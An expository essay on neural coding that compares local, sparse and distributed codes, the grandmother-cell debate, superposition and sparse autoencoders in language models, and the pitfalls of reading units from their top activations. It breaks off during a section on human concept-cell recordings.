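# What a Network's Strongest Responses Show, and What Its Distributed Activity Adds

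## Single units, sparse codes and distributed codes

Neural coding is the study of how activity in a network of simple elements represents things in the world. The network may be biological, with neurons that send each other electrical impulses, or artificial, with numbers that a computer multiplies and adds. In either case, researchers usually find out what an element represents by recording its response to many inputs and looking at which ones produced the strongest responses. If those inputs are all pictures of faces, they label the element a "face cell". How reliable that label is depends on the kind of code the network uses. Neuroscientists have argued about this since the 1960s, and researchers who study language models, the artificial networks that produce text, now have the same problem.

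### Units, activations and thresholds

A *unit* is the element whose response someone measures. It can be a neuron in a brain or in an artificial network. It can also be more abstract, either a direction in activation space or a latent of a sparse autoencoder. A unit's *activation* is a number that measures how strongly it responds to one input. For a biological neuron, this is the firing rate, in impulses per second.

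Activations are graded, but most arguments about codes treat a unit as either active or silent, which requires choosing a threshold. Suppose a unit's activation is 1.0 for a cat, 0.4 for a bat, 0.1 for a dog, and zero for an owl, a trout and an otter. With a threshold of 0.5, the unit responds to one of the six animals and can look like a cat detector. With a threshold of 0.3 it responds to two, and with 0.05 to three, so it can look much less specific. The fraction of inputs that activate the unit above the threshold is its *sparsity*. The term is standard but awkward, since a sparser unit has a lower sparsity.

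Sparsity describes one unit across many inputs. Theorists often ask instead what fraction of all the units is active at one moment, which Földiák (2002), in *Sparse coding in the primate cortex*, calls the activity ratio. In a grid with a column for each unit, a row for each input, and a 1 wherever the unit is active, sparsity is measured down a column and the activity ratio along a row. For on/off units the two have the same average, because both averages count the same 1s. Foldiak and Endres (2008) point out in *Sparse coding* that the averages can differ for graded activations. Brain researchers at the time mostly measured sparsity, because they could test one neuron on many stimuli but could rarely record enough neurons at once to measure the activity ratio.

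### Three codes for six animals

This example has four on/off units and six animals. The table shows three ways of using the units, with units 1 to 4 listed from left to right, 1 for active and 0 for silent.

| Animal | Local code | Sparse code | Dense code |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1000 | 1000 | 1100 |
| dog | 0100 | 0100 | 1010 |
| owl | 0010 | 0010 | 0101 |
| trout | 0001 | 0001 | 0011 |
| bat | none left | 1010 | 0110 |
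| otter | none left | 0101 | 1001 |

In a *local code*, one unit's strong activity stands for one thing only. If unit 1 is on, we can tell that the animal is a cat without checking the other three units. Földiák's example is a computer keyboard, which has one key for each letter. Following the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers, Thomas and French (2016) point out in *Grandmother cells* that several units in a local code can stand for the same grandmother, as long as the activity of any one of them is enough to identify her.

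In a *distributed code*, or population code, a pattern over many units represents each thing, and each unit helps to represent many things. The dense code in the table is distributed, with half the units active for every animal. Unit 1 is active for cat, dog and otter, so its activity rules out some animals but doesn't identify which one is present. The binary code that computers use for characters works the same way.

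The sparse code is also distributed, but fewer units are active at a time, on average a third of them here. With only four units the difference is small, but in a large network a sparse code may use one unit in a hundred. Four of the animals have the same codewords as in the local code, so an experimenter with pictures of only cats, dogs, owls and trout could not tell the two codes apart. The difference shows up only when someone presents a bat and both unit 1 and unit 3 respond.

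The best-known argument against local codes is their limited capacity. A local code with $n$ on/off units can represent at most $n$ things, whereas a distributed code can represent up to $2^n$, because each added unit doubles the number of possible patterns. With four units the limits are 4 and 16, and with a hundred they are 100 and about $10^{30}$. Sparse codes keep a large part of this gain. If exactly 5 of 100 units are active at a time, about 75 million patterns are possible. Földiák concludes that local codes can serve only the most trivial tasks, since even the primate cortex has fewer neurons than there are states of the world to tell apart.

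The argument is sound, but it limits what a population can represent and leaves open what any particular unit does. A brain could still give a few familiar things their own neurons and represent the rest with patterns. Neurons also aren't always in short supply. In Scientific American's *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept*, the neuroscientists Rodrigo Quian Quiroga, Itzhak Fried and Christof Koch compare the roughly 10,000 concepts that a typical person remembers with the billion or so neurons of the medial temporal lobe, a region deep in the brain that is important for memory. By those figures, there are far more neurons than concepts. And no animal comes near to using all $2^n$ patterns, because a lifetime contains far too few experiences.

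The codes also differ in how well they represent two animals at once. When a cat and a trout appear together, all four units of the dense code turn on, as they do for a dog with an owl. The sparse code works better, but a cat with an owl gives 1010, which is the pattern for a bat. Földiák calls absent items that seem to be present in this way "ghost" items. The local code has no ghosts. It also makes learning easy, because strengthening one unit's connections attaches a new fact to one animal without disturbing anything else.

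When each item has its own unit, what a network learns about one item doesn't automatically carry over to similar ones. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986), the chapter that gave the most widely used definition of a distributed code, gives the example of a network learning that chimpanzees like onions. If the patterns for chimpanzee and gorilla overlap, the changed connections also raise the network's estimate that gorillas like onions. With one unit per ape, the same effect requires a separate mechanism. Földiák concludes that the cortex uses sparse codes as a compromise between local and fully distributed codes. Sparse codes store many patterns, learn fast and generalise where patterns overlap.

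Overlap can also carry meaning. Földiák contrasts a code that assigns patterns at random with one in which each unit stands for some property of the thing represented. In the table's sparse code, unit 3 is on for owl and bat, and unit 4 is on for trout and otter, so unit 3 may stand for flight and unit 4 for swimming. Someone who had tested unit 3 on only the first four animals would have called it an owl unit, which fits those results but is wrong about what the unit represents.

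### Grandmother cells and their rivals

The debate over whether the brain uses single cells or populations to represent things began before the recordings that could settle it. *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (Gross, 2002) traces it to William James, who in 1890 imagined one "pontifical" cell to which consciousness attaches. The physiologist Charles Sherrington considered the idea in 1940 and rejected it in favor of "a million-fold democracy whose each unit is a cell", an early statement of population coding.

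The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski took the opposite view in 1967. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had shown that cells at successive stages of the visual system respond to more and more specific patterns. Konorski proposed that this progression continues up to "gnostic" units, each of which represents one whole perception, such as a face, a hand or a place. As further evidence, he cited patients who lose the ability to recognise one class of things after damage to one part of the cortex.

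*Grandmother cell* is now the usual term for a hypothetical neuron that codes for exactly one familiar thing, though authors differ on how strictly to take "exactly". The name came from a joke that Jerry Lettvin told his students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology around 1969. In it, a neurosurgeon named Akakhi Akakhievitch finds some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother, however presented, and removes them from the brain of Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of Philip Roth's *Portnoy's Complaint*. Portnoy still remembers the blintzes he ate every Thursday, but has no idea who cooked them. The surgeon goes on to study grandmother cells. Later retellings often reduce the 18,000 neurons to one, as Quanta Magazine's *Concept Cells Help Your Brain Abstract Information and Build Memories* does, and this has made the idea easier to ridicule.

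In 1972 the British physiologist Horace Barlow proposed a middle position, now called a sparse code, in which a small number of active cells together represent a percept. He thought a single cell could not represent all of a percept's dimensions. He called these cells cardinal cells because cardinals are more numerous than popes and lower in rank.

In the early 1970s Gross and his colleagues found neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys, a late stage of visual processing, that fired selectively to hands and faces. Many people, including Konorski, took them for Konorski's gnostic units. But Gross reports that even the most selective face cells usually also fire, more weakly, to a variety of other faces, and that different cells respond to different aspects of a face. He takes this to suggest that a specialised ensemble of cells represents each face. A cell's strongest response alone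 would suggest that it represents one face, but its weaker responses to other faces are evidence against calling it a grandmother cell.

Whether single neurons or populations matter more is still an open question. In the 2000s, recordings from epilepsy patients renewed interest in single units by revealing concept cells, which respond to very different presentations of one person or thing. György Buzsáki, who has studied the hippocampus for decades, told Quanta Magazine that the brain represents concepts in both single neurons and populations, and asked which matters more. In visual cortex, the evidence tends to favour populations. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes the code there as distributed rather than strongly sparse, and cites spike counts consistent with a code in which all firing rates, including low ones, carry information.

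### Directions, polysemantic neurons and superposition

In an artificial network, researchers can record every neuron on every input, so they can obtain the rows of the grid as easily as the columns. But single neurons are often poor units of analysis. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a *polysemantic* neuron, one that responds to city names, date formats, pieces of program code and proper names. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) observe in *Toy Models of Superposition* that neurons matching one clean property of the input seem to be rare in large language models.

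A layer with $d$ neurons gives $d$ activations for each input, which we can treat as the coordinates of a point in a $d$-dimensional *activation space*. Each neuron is one axis of that space. Every other direction through the origin also defines a unit, whose activation is a weighted sum of the neurons' activations, with weights fixed by the direction. Elhage and colleagues suppose that the network represents each *feature*, roughly a property of the input, by its own direction. If several features are present, their directions add up, each multiplied by the strength of its feature.

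A space of $d$ dimensions can hold only $d$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions nearly at right angles grows exponentially with $d$. In *superposition*, a network stores more features than there are dimensions by using these nearly orthogonal directions. Most features then cannot each have a separate neuron, so we should expect polysemantic neurons. Superposition also causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, a reading along any neighbouring direction is slightly above or below zero, as though other features were faintly present.

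*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three colours and two neurons. Red has the direction $(1, 0)$, green $(-1/2, \sqrt{3}/2)$ and blue $(-1/2, -\sqrt{3}/2)$, three arrows at 120 degrees to each other. To read the colours back, we take the dot product of the activations with each arrow and replace negative results with zero, an operation called ReLU. Pure red gives the readings $1, -1/2, -1/2$, which become $1, 0, 0$, the correct answer. Red with green gives $1/2, 1/2, -1$, which become $1/2, 1/2, 0$, the right two colours at half strength. When all three are fully on, the arrows cancel and every reading is zero, so white is indistinguishable from black. The scheme therefore works as long as few features are active together, which is again the sparsity condition.

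The first neuron in this example activates most strongly for pure red, and a list of its top inputs would contain nothing else. But green and blue each lower its activation by half a unit, so it helps represent all three colours.

Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements without anyone designing them. They trained small networks to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were frequently active, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80 percent of inputs, the network stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. These were toy networks trained on artificial data, and the researchers are unsure how far the results apply to large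 models.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove limits on how many on/off features can be active at once before the readout fails, when $n$ directions share $d$ dimensions. Their only change to the colour readout is to add a small negative number before the ReLU, which cancels the interference. If features come on independently at random and the directions are well spread out, the readout very probably finds exactly the active ones when up to about $d/\log n$ are on at once. Guaranteeing this for every possible combination is harder, and for the best-spread directions the guarantee holds up to the order of $\sqrt{d}$. The proofs assume that the directions are known, but in a real model they are not, and finding them is a separate task.

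### How a sparse autoencoder works

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train to find such directions. It rewrites a model's activations as a weighted sum of *latents*, each with its own direction in activation space. Only a few of the many latents are active at a time. *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), an early demonstration from the AI company Anthropic, decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text.

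Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. Halfway through the model they recorded a vector of activations $\mathbf{x}$ for each token, a word or piece of a word. The first part of the SAE, the encoder, computes the activation of each latent $i$:

$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

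The dot product measures how well $\mathbf{x}$ matches the latent's encoder weights $\mathbf{e}_i$. The bias $b_i$ then shifts the result, and ReLU sets it to zero if it is negative. A negative bias therefore acts as a threshold, which training chooses separately for each latent. The decoder rebuilds the model's activations from the $F$ latents:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{c} + f_1 \mathbf{d}_1 + f_2 \mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + f_F \mathbf{d}_F$$

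Here $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of latent $i$, also called its decoder vector, and $\mathbf{c}$ is a constant offset. Training adjusts all the weights and biases to make the following loss small, on average over many tokens:

$$\text{loss} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \left( f_1 \|\mathbf{d}_1\| + f_2 \|\mathbf{d}_2\| + \dots + f_F \|\mathbf{d}_F\| \right)$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalizes activity, with weight $\lambda$. Each activation is multiplied by the length of its decoder vector because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by making activations tiny and decoder vectors long. A latent's activity lowers the total loss only where it reduces the error by more than it increases the weighted penalty.

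The largest of their three SAEs had about 34 million latents, and in all three, fewer than 300 were active per token on average. Földiák describes the same change in the visual system, from a dense code on few units to a sparse code on many. Primary visual cortex has roughly a hundred times as many neurons as the optic nerve has fibres.

The reconstructions accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the model's activations, so the latents may miss up to about a third of it. In the largest SAE, 65 percent of the latents never activated in a sample of ten million tokens. The penalty on activity probably also affects how latents respond to weak features. A faint trace of a feature improves the reconstruction very little, so the training loss may be lowest when its latent stays at zero. For anyone who reads latents as detectors, an inactive latent is therefore weak evidence that the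 feature is absent.

### Twenty inputs about one thing

Suppose the twenty inputs in a large dataset that activate a unit most strongly are all about owls. Owls are rare in most datasets, so this is very unlikely to be chance. We can conclude that the unit's highest activations on this dataset occur on inputs about owls. This is also evidence against some codes. If the unit responded as strongly to cats and bats as to owls, as unit 2 of the dense code does, cats and bats should have appeared among the twenty.

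A list of a unit's twenty strongest responses does not show whether the code is local or sparse. If the dataset contains no bats, a flight unit and an owl unit produce the same list. If it does contain bats but the unit responds to them at 0.4 and to owls at 1.0, a few dozen owls are enough to keep every bat out of the top twenty. The list may also cover a very small proportion of the unit's activity. A unit that is active on one token in ten thousand is active a thousand times in ten million tokens, so twenty examples are 2 percent of those activations, all from the top of the range.

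Templeton and colleagues used lists of this length. They write that the examples "suggest interpretations", and they also set out to establish two claims about each feature: that the concept is reliably present when the unit is active, and that changing the unit's activation changes the model's output to match. Neither claim covers owls that don't activate the unit. Counting those requires starting from a collection of owls and checking the unit's response to each. The top-twenty list can't be used for this because it contains only the inputs that activate the unit most strongly.

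## Stating what is claimed when a unit is said to represent something

Someone who calls a unit an "owl unit" may be making any of five claims: an owl is present when the unit is active, the unit is active when an owl is present, the unit responds to nothing else, other parts of the network can read the presence of an owl from it, or the network uses it to deal with owls. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a list of top examples bears directly on only one.

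### Five claims and the evidence for each

*Specificity* is how often X is present when the unit is active. To measure it, we choose a threshold, take a random sample of the inputs that activate the unit above it, and count how many contain X. The sample must cover the whole range of activations above the threshold, not only the highest. Machine learning researchers call this precision. In medicine and signal detection, "specificity" means the proportion of inputs without X on which the unit is inactive, which we call the *true-negative rate*.

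*Sensitivity* is how often the unit is active when X is present. Measuring it requires a set of inputs that contain X, chosen without looking at the unit's activations.

*Exclusivity*, the claim that the unit responds to nothing else, goes further than high specificity because it covers every possible input. One counterexample refutes it, but confirming it would require testing every input. In *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018) trained very small networks to sort 500 strings of 500 bits into ten classes, then checked every string. A hidden unit (one between the input and the output) counted as local if its activations for one class did not overlap with its activations for the other nine. Usually between 0 and 10 percent of the hidden units passed. There are $2^{500}$ possible strings of that length, so the test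 establishes exclusivity only over the strings in the experiment. The researchers accept this and leave it to experimenters and reviewers to decide what a reasonable set of inputs is.

*Readability* means that other parts of the network can get X from the unit, which takes more than the information being there. Plaut and McClelland (2010), in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, give the example of the retina, which contains everything a person needs to recognise an object in view but cannot support recognition by itself. Later visual areas first have to put the information into another form. Evidence for readability must therefore show that the unit connects to later units and that the readout is simple enough for them to compute. In most artificial networks, a unit in the next layer takes a weighted sum and applies something like a ReLU. It can compute a threshold on one activation,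 but it may not be able to compute what an elaborate trained decoder does.

*Use* means that what the network does about X depends on the unit. Thomas and French distinguish use from mere response with an imaginary food-serving machine. A neural network takes a customer's weight, cholesterol and other measurements and serves pie, salad, noodles or steak. An extra output, which learns in the same way as the others, lights a lamp in a different color for each dish. An observer can predict the dish from the lamp's color, but the lamp has no connection to the serving arms, so removing it would not change what the machine serves.

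Thomas and French describe three ways a brain could connect grandmother cells to the neurons that produce behavior. The cells could be a dead end, like the lamp. They could be a bottleneck through which nearly all information about grandmother must pass. Or they could send signals alongside a large distributed population that can produce the behavior without them, which Thomas and French consider most likely. The cells would respond just as selectively in all three cases. Only if they were a bottleneck would losing a few of them destroy recognition of one person and leave everything else intact, and Thomas and French found no report of a patient with such a loss. This is limited evidence against a bottleneck, because an injury is unlikely to remove all the cells for one person while sparing their neighbors. The direct test is to change the unit's activation and see whether behavior concerning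 X changes.

### A million tokens and a perfect top twenty

Suppose X occurs on 1,000 of the one million tokens in a dataset. A unit fires (its activation exceeds the chosen threshold) on 400 tokens, 200 of which are X. Its twenty strongest activations are all on X.

| | X present | X absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit fires | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Unit silent | 800 | 998,800 | 999,600 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

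The specificity is $200/400$, or 50 percent, and the sensitivity is $200/1{,}000$, or 20 percent. To someone who reads only the top twenty, the unit looks like a perfect detector, because all 200 false alarms are further down the list and the 800 misses aren't on it.

The unit still carries a lot of information about X. A random token has a 0.1 percent chance of being X, while a token on which the unit fires has a 50 percent chance, which is 500 times as high. When the unit doesn't fire, the chance falls only slightly, from 0.1 to 0.08 percent. A researcher can use the unit to find examples of X to read, since half the tokens it fires on are X, but it is a poor detector because it misses four out of five cases.

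Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. If we raise it until only the top twenty remain, specificity rises to 100 percent and sensitivity falls to 2 percent. Lowering it may recover some of the 800 misses but usually adds false alarms. If the unit's activation on the missed tokens is exactly zero, as it often is for sparse autoencoder latents, no threshold can separate them from the other tokens with zero activation.

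The true-negative rate is $998{,}800/999{,}000$, or 99.98 percent, so the unit is extremely specific in the medical sense of the word. That figure is nearly useless here, because a unit that fired on 400 tokens at random would reach about 99.96 percent just by firing so rarely.

Specificity and sensitivity also depend on what X is. Suppose X is "owl" and the 200 false alarms are all about bats. If we relabel the unit "animals that fly at night", its specificity becomes 100 percent, though the unit itself hasn't changed. The 800 missed owls are still misses under the new label, and any bats the unit missed become misses too. The table gives no evidence about readability or use.

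### Bowers and his critics

The longest argument over these claims concerns grandmother cells. Bowers defended them in a 2009 article in *Psychological Review*, and two groups of critics replied in the same journal in 2010. Bowers's definition, which Roy (2013) quotes in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, is that each unit stands for a single familiar thing and has no direct part in representing others.

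In *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, Bowers limits his hypothesis to familiar categories, such as well-known people, objects and words. On his account, a neuron responds most strongly to one category and may respond more weakly to similar ones, and the brain identifies the category when the neuron's firing passes some threshold. He says critics keep refuting a different hypothesis, which requires a neuron for every face, scene or sentence that a person could ever meet. He agrees that no brain has enough neurons for that, but says nobody ever held that view. He makes the same complaint about a 2017 study of face cells in monkeys, which used unfamiliar human faces, and he repeated the general charge with two colleagues in *Researchers Keep Rejecting Grandmother Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments* (2019).

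So Bowers claims that the neuron is specific above a threshold, not at every level of activation, and that the brain reads the neuron at that threshold and uses the result. This position is coherent, and a weak response to a second face does not refute it. But someone has to fix the threshold on other grounds, because for nearly any unit we can find a level above which only the stimulus it responds to most strongly remains, as happened when we cut the million-token unit down to its top twenty. A grandmother cell in Bowers's sense should also pass the same threshold in most of grandmother's appearances, so the hypothesis implies high sensitivity too, which experimenters measure less often.

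Units of this kind arise in artificial networks without anyone designing them. In the bit-string networks, Gale and colleagues counted about 18 local units on average. The average rose to about 74 when they used dropout, a technique that switches off hidden units at random during training, at a rate of 90 percent. They suggest that local codes protect against noise. A pattern over all the units loses some information whenever any of them are switched off, but a single unit usually stays on at moderate dropout rates, and a few duplicates make the code more reliable.

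Plaut and McClelland, who work with distributed models of the mind, object first that a code can be called local or distributed only relative to a chosen set of entities, such as letters or words. Their example is a model of reading that McClelland helped to build, with one layer of units for letters and another for words. The word "time" activates four letter units, each of which also takes part in many other words, so the letter layer is local for letters but distributed for words.

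Plaut and McClelland also object to Bowers's distinction between what a neuron responds to and what it "codes for", because he never defined the second. Responses alone cannot show what a unit codes for, since even a local code produces activity in several units at once. In the reading model, the input "blur" strongly activates its own word unit and partly activates the unit for "blue". Plaut and McClelland suspect that Bowers is talking about where the network stores its knowledge, which is in the connections. If we delete the unit for "time", the model no longer recognizes "time" as a word. If they are right about what Bowers means, recordings of highly selective neurons are only indirect evidence for his view, because they measure activity and not connections.

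Their main objection is to the phrase "one thing". Bowers presumably ate a piece of toast one morning and recognised it as toast, although he had never seen that piece before, so he must have relied on his experience of other toast. A unit could represent toast in general, but there are many kinds of bread and many ways of toasting it, and any set of units will group together some pieces whose differences sometimes matter. If every piece instead has its own unit, then recognising a new piece depends on many units together, and the knowledge is distributed after all.

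In 2010, Bowers replied to the same argument about a tulip on McClelland's table. He said the tulip needs its own unit only if McClelland can tell it from other tulips. Otherwise a general tulip unit is enough, and the look of this particular tulip may come from the set of neurons active at all levels of the visual system. This reply deals with objects that a person meets only once, but it leaves the differences between tulips to a pattern over many neurons, which is close to what Plaut and McClelland wanted. The two sides still disagree about whether the brain identifies the object as a tulip through a single unit and its copies or through the pattern.

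The other reply came from Quian Quiroga, a discoverer of concept cells, writing with Kreiman. In *Measuring sparseness in the brain* (2010), they argue that local, distributed and grandmother-cell codes lie on one continuum, and that a measure of sparseness describes a real neuron better than any of the three names. They expect distributed codes in early sensory areas and sparser ones higher up. Quian Quiroga doesn't regard the concept cells he found as grandmother cells in the strict sense. In *Can a Single Neuron Tell Halle Berry From Grandma Esther?*, Zimmer reports Quian Quiroga's estimate that each neuron can respond to a few dozen of the many thousands of images a person can recognise.

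### Which disagreements are about words

Roy cites one such neuron, recorded in the hippocampus, that fired to three pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name. It also fired, less strongly, to the actress Whoopi Goldberg. None of the parties needs to dispute the recording, so their disagreement so far is about what to call the neuron. The response to Goldberg disqualifies it as a grandmother cell on a strict definition, but not on Bowers's. Quian Quiroga would call it a sparse, invariant neuron.

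Definitions of "grandmother cell" differ on whether the term covers neurons that respond to a whole category, such as hands. Roy includes them, because a category is also a complex concept. *Grandmother cells and the distinction between local and distributed* (2017) reserves the name for a unit that responds to one particular object, such as one's own right hand, and uses Konorski's term "gnostic unit" for one that responds to all hands. The paper counts both as local codes. No experiment could decide between these definitions, but a reader who misses the difference may think the researchers disagree about the brain.

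Other questions about the Winfrey neuron are empirical, even if they are hard to answer. How many other people would activate it, and how strongly? Do the neurons that receive its signals ignore the weaker response to Goldberg, as Bowers's threshold requires, or use it, as a population code would? Would the patient still recognise Winfrey without this neuron and any copies of it? A measure of sparseness addresses only the first question, and only for the inputs that experimenters present. It therefore cannot settle the dispute between Bowers and his critics, which is mainly about readability and use.

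### Selectivity measures that disagree

Even claims about a unit's responses depend on the measure used. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, reported that image networks trained only to recognise scenes also develop units that detect objects. (A CNN, or convolutional neural network, applies the same small filters across a whole image.) In this line of work, a unit counted as an object detector if more than 75 percent of the 60 images that activated it most strongly showed the same thing.

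Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, compared this criterion with several others on the same units. They used AlexNet, a network from 2012 that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. They fed it the 721,536 photographs that it classified correctly and analysed 5,210 units in its last three hidden layers. One of the other measures was a class-selectivity index that Morcos and colleagues had used in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018):

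$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_A - \mu_{\text{other}}}{\mu_A + \mu_{\text{other}}}$$

Here $\mu_A$ is the unit's mean activation on the class with the highest mean, and $\mu_{\text{other}}$ is its mean activation on everything else. When the class is rare, the index can be very high even for a poor detector. Suppose the million-token unit's activation averages 1.0 when it fires, both on X and on other tokens, and is zero otherwise. Its mean is then 0.2 over the X tokens and about 0.0002 over the rest, which gives an index of 0.998 for a unit that misses 80 percent of X and is wrong half the time when it fires. The index can also understate how informative a unit is. Morcos and colleagues point out that a unit with a little information about every class scores low.

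The next table shows the results for an AlexNet unit that responds to Monarch butterflies. Maximum informedness is the sensitivity plus the true-negative rate minus one, at the threshold that makes this total largest.

| Measure | Score of the butterfly unit |
|---|---|
| Butterflies among the 60 strongest images | 0.98 |
| Class-selectivity index | 0.92 |
| Maximum informedness | 0.82 |
| Sensitivity with the threshold set at the 60 strongest images | 0.05 |
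| Every butterfly above every other image | no |

The sensitivity is 0.05 because the list of 60 images includes only 59 of the dataset's 1,241 butterflies. Part of the reason it is so low is the list's length, since 60 images cannot include more than 60 butterflies. At a lower threshold the unit detects at least 82 percent of them, because informedness can never exceed sensitivity. It does not activate at all for 72 of the butterfly photographs. But butterflies are so rare that far more images of other things also exceed a low threshold. If only a tenth of the other photographs did, there would be about 72,000 of them. No threshold therefore makes the unit both detect most butterflies and respond mainly to butterflies.

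Gale and colleagues analysed 2,239 units in one layer of AlexNet. Of these, 1,487 had a class-selectivity index above 0.9, but for only 14 units did more than 90 percent of the 60 strongest images come from one category. No unit in the sample passed the strict test that every image of a class should activate it more than every other image. The best unit responded more strongly to 8 percent of the images in its class than to any image outside it. Gale and colleagues contrast this with small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. Bowers and others had found units in these networks that pass the test for particular letters or words. Those units appeared when the network had to hold several words in memory at once, but not when it learned words one at a time. Bowers's explanation is that local units avoid the ghost items that overlapping patterns for several words would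 produce. AlexNet has to name only one thing per photograph, which could explain why it lacks such units. But it is also much larger, and Gale and colleagues accept that size may be the real reason for the difference.

Different measures can even suggest different labels for the same unit. When people looked at synthetic images generated to strongly activate one AlexNet unit, they said "dogs". The photograph that activated the unit most also showed a dog, a flat-coated retriever. But the category with the highest mean activation was "monitor", meaning a computer screen.

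Gale and colleagues regard the standard for the word "detector" as a matter of terminology, but suggest that a reasonable one would require some threshold at which the unit has more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. At its threshold, the million-token unit meets neither condition, with 200 hits, 800 misses and 200 false alarms. AlexNet's scores are no guide to current language models, but the measures diverge for arithmetical reasons that apply to any unit and any rare X.

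Knauer and Rodner (2026) use a different kind of measure in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*. They examined TabPFN, a general-purpose network for making predictions from tables of data, using records of emergency patients. The concepts were diagnostic codes. For each concept, they ranked the network's neurons by mutual information, which measures how much a neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about whether the concept is present. A neuron's *surprisal* for a concept is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the fraction of neurons that rank at least as high. Its selectivity for that concept is this surprisal divided by the sum of its surprisals for all the concepts.

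A neuron with information about only one concept would score 1. Most neurons were not selective, and the highest score was 0.73, for a neuron associated with congenital malformations. Knauer and Rodner conclude that they found moderately selective neurons but no grandmother cells. The best candidates were statistically significant on two of the four prediction tasks. Knauer and Rodner also warn that shorter lists of concepts tend to give higher scores. If the list has only one concept, any neuron with a surprisal above zero scores exactly 1. This illustrates Plaut and McClelland's point that selectivity has a value only relative to a chosen set of entities.

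### Turning the label into a claim that could fail

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that in much work on single units, researchers never state what result would count against their claims. Striking pictures make this worse because they give readers a feeling of understanding, whether or not the pictures are typical of the unit. Leavitt and Morcos advise researchers to be more sceptical the more intuitive a picture feels, and to report where an example lies in the whole distribution of activations.

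They give an example of a hypothesis improved in stages. It starts as "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function", where DNN means deep neural network. No experiment could refute this, because "foundation" has no definite meaning. The next version predicts that selective neurons exist. That could turn out to be false, but selective neurons might exist without mattering. A better version predicts that removing selective neurons lowers the network's accuracy. The strongest predicts that removing neurons selective for curves lowers accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. This version also includes a rival hypothesis, that the network relies on features spread across neurons. If so, removing a direction that represents curves should do more damage than removing any single neuron.

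This scheme is mainly about whether a network uses a unit. Leavitt and Morcos regard proof that something exists as weak evidence, and they are right if the aim is to explain how a network works. But someone who wants a detector may not care whether the network uses the unit, and claims about specificity and sensitivity can be just as falsifiable. For the million-token unit, "this unit represents X" could become "on this dataset and at this threshold, at least 90 percent of the tokens on which the unit fires are X, and the unit fires on at least 80 percent of the tokens that are X". The counts show that both parts of this claim are false. A claim about use might be that setting the unit to zero increases the model's errors on text about X more than setting a random unit that fires equally often to zero.

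Both versions need a written definition of X from before anyone looks at the unit's responses. Otherwise, a researcher who finds 200 bats among the owls can change the definition from owls to night-flying animals to fit the results.

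## Allowing for what was never shown

The evidence that a concept cell responds to only one concept comes from very few inputs. A typical recording session shows a patient about a hundred people, places and things, while an adult recognises ten thousand or more. A cell that responds to one of the hundred might respond to another hundred among the rest, and the experimenters would not see it. They can't show a patient everything, but they record many cells at once, and the number of cells that respond to none of the hundred is good evidence of how selective the responding cells are.

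### How researchers find a concept cell

The recordings come from people with epilepsy that drugs do not control. Before deciding on surgery, doctors implant thin electrodes deep in the brain for about a week to find out where the seizures start. Only medical needs determine where the electrodes go. Many end in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, the amygdala and the cortex beside them. Fine wires at the tip of each electrode pick up the impulses of nearby neurons, and software sorts the impulses by their shape. If it can't separate the impulses of two or three neighbouring neurons, it groups them as one "multi-unit".

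Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, searched for concept cells in eight patients. In a morning screening session, a patient saw an average of 94 pictures of famous people, landmark buildings, animals and objects, some chosen after an interview with the patient. Each picture appeared on a laptop for one second, six times, in random order. To keep their attention on the screen, patients pressed a key to report whether the picture showed a human face. The researchers quickly worked out which pictures at least one unit had responded to. In a test session soon afterwards, they showed three to eight views of each person or thing in those pictures, and in most sessions the written names too.

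They counted a unit as responding to a picture if it fired at least two impulses between 0.3 and 1 second after the picture appeared and its response exceeded its mean baseline activity by more than five standard deviations. The window starts late because these cells respond slowly. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* gives a typical delay of about 300 milliseconds, at least 100 milliseconds longer than in the visual areas that send them input.

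The best-known unit in the study was in one patient's hippocampus. It was nearly silent before the pictures appeared, fired to all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself, and gave no significant response to any of the other 80 pictures. Those 80 included photographs of Aniston with the actor Brad Pitt, which Quian Quiroga and colleagues counted as pictures of something else. The unit made no errors if it is judged as a detector of Aniston by herself, but it missed those photographs if it is judged as a detector of Aniston in any picture. A unit in another patient fired to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her in costume as Catwoman, and her written name, but not to other pictures of Catwoman.

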